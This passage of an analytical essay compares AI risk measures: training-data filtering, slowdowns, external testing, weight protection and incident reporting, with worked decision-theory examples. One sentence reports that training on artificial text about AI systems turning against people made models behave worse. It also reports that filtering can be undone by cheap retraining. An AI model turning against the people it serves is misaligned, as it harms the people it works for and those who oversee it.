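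The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than guessing in one format, but did no worse on unrelated subjects. The effect also withstood attempts to teach the knowledge back, lasting through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They removed individual tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, learning the subject then took 7,000 times as much computing power.

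Despite these impressive results, O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard may be cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than computing, since a relatively harmless dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but none of the combinations withstood further training and supplied information together.

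In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. As they grew, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the losses were in a single family of viruses. Retraining the largest model on the missing data cost about $80 and restored its performance.

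Filtering training data can backfire when it targets behaviour rather than knowledge. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse, to a model's training data made the model more toxic but easier to steer away from toxicity. After steering, it was less toxic than models trained on clean text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, while precise scientific facts come from a few documents and are hard to reconstruct without them.

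That distinction seems about right, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) complicates it. Training on artificial text about AI systems that turn against people made models behave worse, so leaving out such text might improve behaviour. The effect of filtering evidently depends on which subject is removed, and it also depends on how broad that subject is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that removing a whole scientific field gives lasting protection, while removing a niche topic does not.

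### Slowing down frontier training

A deliberate slowdown would give safety researchers more time before more dangerous AI systems arrive. Whether it reduces harm overall is disputed, partly because a less careful developer might take the lead. In the race models described earlier, slowing down reduced overall harm in some cases but not in others.

Economists also disagree about where knowledge of the danger will come from. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contrasts two models from 2024. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which favours delay. In Gans's model, they learn by using the technology, which can favour faster adoption if they can withdraw it later. Someone who thinks that laboratory research will reveal most of the dangers should find Acemoglu and Lensman's model more persuasive.

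The lag AISI reports between private and open models gives a rough limit on what a partial slowdown could achieve. If every company with private models paused while open developers kept their present pace, they would reach today's private level of cyber skill in about four to seven months. Even a longer pause would delay the next advance in these skills by no more than that. A single company's pause would probably achieve less, since its nearest private rivals are closer. But open developers might also slow down if they had nobody to imitate.

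Wider agreement would remove this limit, but uncertainty makes agreement harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

### The five measures compared

| Measure | Outcome | Direction | Strongest backfire route | Size or bound | Main cost |
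|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External testing | Harm from flaws the developer missed | Helps; testers keep finding flaws, and developers fix some | False reassurance | No measured effect on harm | Staff time, delay, possible leaks |
| Protecting weights | Harm from stolen models | Helps, by mechanism | Keeps out useful testers | About 4 to 7 months' delay for some cyber criminals | Security work, slower research |
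| Incident reporting | Harm from repeated failures | Probably helps, by mechanism and analogy | False alarms, or tips for attackers | At most the harm from repeats | Monitoring and investigation |
| Filtering hazardous knowledge | Misuse of the model's knowledge | Helps on tests of that knowledge | Removing examples of bad behaviour can make a model harder to correct | Large on tests, but cheap to undo with the right data | Under 1% of training compute in one study, plus lost useful knowledge |
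| Slowing frontier training | Harm from dangerous models | Disputed | A less careful rival takes the lead | About 4 to 7 months' delay in cyber skills if open developers continue | Delayed benefits |

Filtering training data comes closest to being justified by the direction of its effect alone. A developer about to train a general language model and publish its weights can filter out a field of dangerous biology using less than 1% more computing, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. The developer only needs to believe that the benefit is worth the extra computing. The argument is weaker for a protein model, because researchers may have good reasons to use it to study viruses. For filters that remove toxic text, even the direction of the effect is disputed.

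External testing, protecting weights and incident reporting need bounds on their effects, since each is expensive and they compete for the same money and staff. The surveys showed strong expert support for all three, but that doesn't help a funder choose among them. Some external testing is already required. Illinois requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year, and the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use qualified outside evaluators. These companies mainly have to decide how much access to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for extensive access and compares the alternative to letting companies mark their own homework.

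No bound on the benefits of a slowdown can settle whether to slow down while people still disagree about whether it would help. They first need to find out what exactly they disagree about.

### Finding the comparison that decides

When a diagram of signed influences like Wellman's fills up with question marks, a method from Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues (2000), in *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs*, can trace them back to their source. ("QPN" is short for qualitative probabilistic network, the technical name for such a diagram.)

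In a simplified diagram, a slowdown gives safety researchers more time, which makes the leading model less dangerous. It also makes a careless rival more likely to take the lead, which makes the leading model more dangerous. A more dangerous model causes more accidents and more misuse, and both increase total harm. Multiplying and adding the signs gives a question mark for the model's danger, and that one conflict also produces the question marks for accidents, misuse and total harm.

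The method finds it in four steps.

1. Delete everything that is not on a path from the slowdown to total harm.
2. List the points that every remaining path passes through. Here the only one between the slowdown and total harm is the danger of the leading model.
3. Start with the listed point closest to the final outcome and work backwards. At each one, check whether knowing its direction would settle the direction of the outcome. The last point that passes is the *pivot*. If none passes, the outcome itself is the pivot.
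4. Compare the strengths of the conflicting paths into the pivot. The stronger path gives the direction.

In this example the pivot is the danger of the leading model. If we knew that a slowdown reduced it, we would know that accidents, misuse and total harm all fell. To find out whether a slowdown reduces the danger, we would have to compare how much the extra research lowers it with how much the change of leader raises it. Estimates of how many accidents a dangerous model causes would not help us find this out.

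To see what that involves, suppose that extra research makes the careful company's model 20% less dangerous, and that a careless rival's model is twice as dangerous as the careful company's is now. If *q* is the probability that the slowdown hands over the lead, it reduces the danger when

0.8(1 − *q*) + 2*q* < 1,

which means that *q* must be below one sixth. People who disagree about a slowdown could argue about this number instead of about slowdowns in general.

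The answer depends on what the diagram includes, because Renooij and colleagues' method can only find conflicts between effects that are drawn in it. If the diagram includes an arrow for medicines delayed by the slowdown, some harm no longer passes through the danger of the leading model, and total harm becomes the pivot. Even if the slowdown makes the leading model safer, someone still has to compare that gain with the harm from delayed medicines.

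*Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 1998) describes a program that adds numbers a little at a time. In its example, a flu shot makes flu less likely but hurts, and both flu and pain reduce well-being, so the directions alone don't show whether the shot helps overall. The program combines the probabilities for one intermediate factor, such as the pain, into a single direct link from the shot to well-being. It then checks whether the signs of the effects now agree, and stops as soon as they do.

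Liu and Wellman tried this on thousands of random ten-factor diagrams in which full calculation gave a clear direction. On average, the program skipped about 30% of the steps in sparse diagrams and about 15% in dense ones. They also proved that no method can be efficient in every case unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is actually easy. Most arguments about AI safety involve far too few factors for that limit to matter, but the probabilities needed for a full calculation are scarce.

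### What a test is worth

Once a funder knows which comparison matters, it can ask how much measuring it would help. Suppose the funder must put its whole budget into either A, which prevents exactly 3 units of harm, or B, which prevents between 0 and 7. As before, minimax regret picks B, with a largest regret of 3.

Now suppose that a perfectly reliable test can show which half of its range B's effect lies in.

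- If B prevents between 0 and 3.5 units, the funder chooses A, which is at most 0.5 units worse than B.
- If B prevents between 3.5 and 7 units, the funder chooses B, which is certain to beat A.

The test cuts the largest regret from 3 to 0.5. Someone who thinks all values of B are equally likely would value the test less, because it raises the amount they expect to prevent by only 0.625 units. They would choose B without the test and expect to prevent 3.5 units, compared with 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5.25 = 4.125 units with the test.

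Where the test divides the range matters more than how precise it sounds. If a test shows whether B is above or below some value *c* between 0 and 6, the largest remaining regret is the distance from *c* to 3. A test at exactly 3 removes all regret, because the funder then knows which measure is better. Asking whether B does more than A is therefore more useful than asking how much B does.

Some findings would not help this funder. If a study showed that B could prevent at most 6.5 units, the funder would still choose B, and the largest regret would still be 3. The funder would switch to A only if the upper limit fell below 6. By contrast, showing that B prevents at least 1 unit would cut the largest regret to 2.

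A funder that can divide its budget needs the test less, because dividing the budget already limits the largest regret to about 1.7. The test would reduce that to about 0.4.

### Trial release before full release

Sometimes the only way to find out how much harm a product does is to let people use it. Guerreiro and colleagues model a regulator that can allow a trial with a limited number of users before deciding whether everyone else can use the product. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release.

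Their model has two periods and one developer. Each user benefits from the product, but its use also harms other people by an amount unknown at the start. The more people use the product in the first period, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is before the second. If the expected benefit already at least equals the expected harm, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise, it permits a trial of limited size, then approves or withdraws the product depending on the result.

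An invented example shows why a trial can be worthwhile even when it is expected to do harm. Suppose a product has a million possible users, each of whom gains 6 units from using it. The harm to others is equally likely to be 2 or 18 units per user, an average of 10, so each trial user brings an expected net loss to society of 4 units. A trial with *m* users reveals the true harm with probability √(*m*/500,000), reaching certainty at 500,000 users. If the harm is 2, the regulator approves the product and society gains 4 units per user in the second period. If the harm is 18, or if the trial reveals nothing, the product stays off the market.

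The two periods count equally, so the expected gain from the trial is

−4*m* + √(*m*/500,000) × 0.5 × 4 × 1,000,000.

The expected gain is largest, at 500,000 units, when the trial includes 125,000 users, which gives it an even chance of revealing the harm. Releasing the product to everyone at once has an expected loss of 2 million units, even if the regulator withdraws it in the second period when it proves harmful.

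Economists would usually recommend taxing the developer instead. If the developer had to pay for all the harm its product did, it would make the same choices as a regulator with the same beliefs. But suppose the developer is more optimistic and thinks there is a seven in eight chance that the harm is only 2 units per user. It expects to pay 4 units per user and charges 6, so it releases the product to everyone. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

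The regulator could charge for the harm that it expects itself, which is 10 units per user at first. Full release would then lose the developer money in the first period. However, an optimist expects good news from a trial and would run one with about 383,000 users, three times too many. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A cap of 125,000 users works whatever the developer believes. (Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that took all the revenue from any other trial size would do so too, but this is a cap by another name.)

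The result depends on several assumptions that fit some AI risks badly. One is that the regulator can withdraw the product. If it can't, the trial has no value in this model, and the regulator should allow or forbid release based on the expected harm. This assumption fails for published weights, which nobody can recall. A company can still offer a model through an interface first, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, but Moonshot planned to publish the weights within 11 days, which leaves little time to learn.

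The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. That is reasonable for fraud or bad advice, but a single user of a very dangerous AI system might cause a catastrophe during the trial. The model leaves out rival developers, who could gain ground while one developer waits, and it evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs, which may be wrong. Calculating the cap also requires the sizes of the effects. I used the figures 6, 2 and 18, and a regulator who knows only that a product does some good and some harm couldn't do the calculation.

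Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well in other conditions, particularly when developers know much more than regulators, the two hold similar beliefs, and courts can trace harm to its source.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

The test of B looked like a bargain because it was instantaneous. Suppose instead that the funder has a five-year programme, the effects accumulate evenly over that time, and the funder pays for nothing until the test is finished. If the test takes a share *t* of the five years, the largest regret is whichever is greater of

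7*t* and 0.5 + 3*t*.

The first applies when B turns out to prevent 7 units, and the second when it prevents 3.5 and the funder chooses A. A one-year test gives a largest regret of 1.4, still much less than 3. But once *t* passes 3/7, or about two years and two months, the funder would do better to choose B without testing it. For the person who thinks all values of B are equally likely, the limit is only about nine months.

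Those limits apply when the funder does nothing in the meantime. If it pays for B during a one-year test and can switch to A afterwards, the largest regret is only 0.6. Acting while measuring is usually better than waiting, as it is when a divided budget also serves as an experiment. If the first step is hard to undo, the funder can't do this, and a longer wait may be worthwhile.

Waiting for a measurement also does more harm than good when no likely result would change the decision, or when the result will be out of date by the time it arrives. Results from a two-year study of how well testers find flaws in today's models might barely apply to the models of 2028. A developer that can filter its training data with less than 1% more computing has little reason to wait for an estimate of how many attacks this will prevent, because adding the filter later would mean training the model again.

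### What to measure first

The most useful missing measurement is probably how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best private ones in dangerous skills other than hacking, especially in biology. AISI has published the lag only for cyber skills and warns against applying it elsewhere. Knowing the lag in other skills would help in assessing three of the five measures. The lag limits how long protecting weights can keep a skill from people who could use an open model, and how long a partial slowdown can hold. It also affects the value of a filter, which achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model without one. Researchers could measure the lag in weeks or months by giving old and new models the same tests, as AISI already does.

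The lag would not measure how much harm those skills cause. But if it were close to zero in some field, a funder would know that protecting weights could do little there against people who would use an open model, and could move that part of the money elsewhere.

For external testing, a good first step is to estimate how many flaws testers miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same method could be applied to flaws by having two teams test the same model separately. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it has also found a quarter of all flaws, there are 15 × 4 = 60 in total, and the teams together have found only 30.

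Both teams will probably find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. Their findings will then overlap more than they would by chance, so the true total is probably above 60. Here again, an assumption about direction gives a bound, and this one is worrying if the company is about to announce that its model passed.

For incident reporting, someone could use existing records to estimate how much of the harm came from failures that resembled an earlier one. Missing reports would distort the estimate, and people would disagree about which failures are similar. It would still be an easy way to find out whether the most that reporting could prevent is closer to 10% of the harm or 60%.
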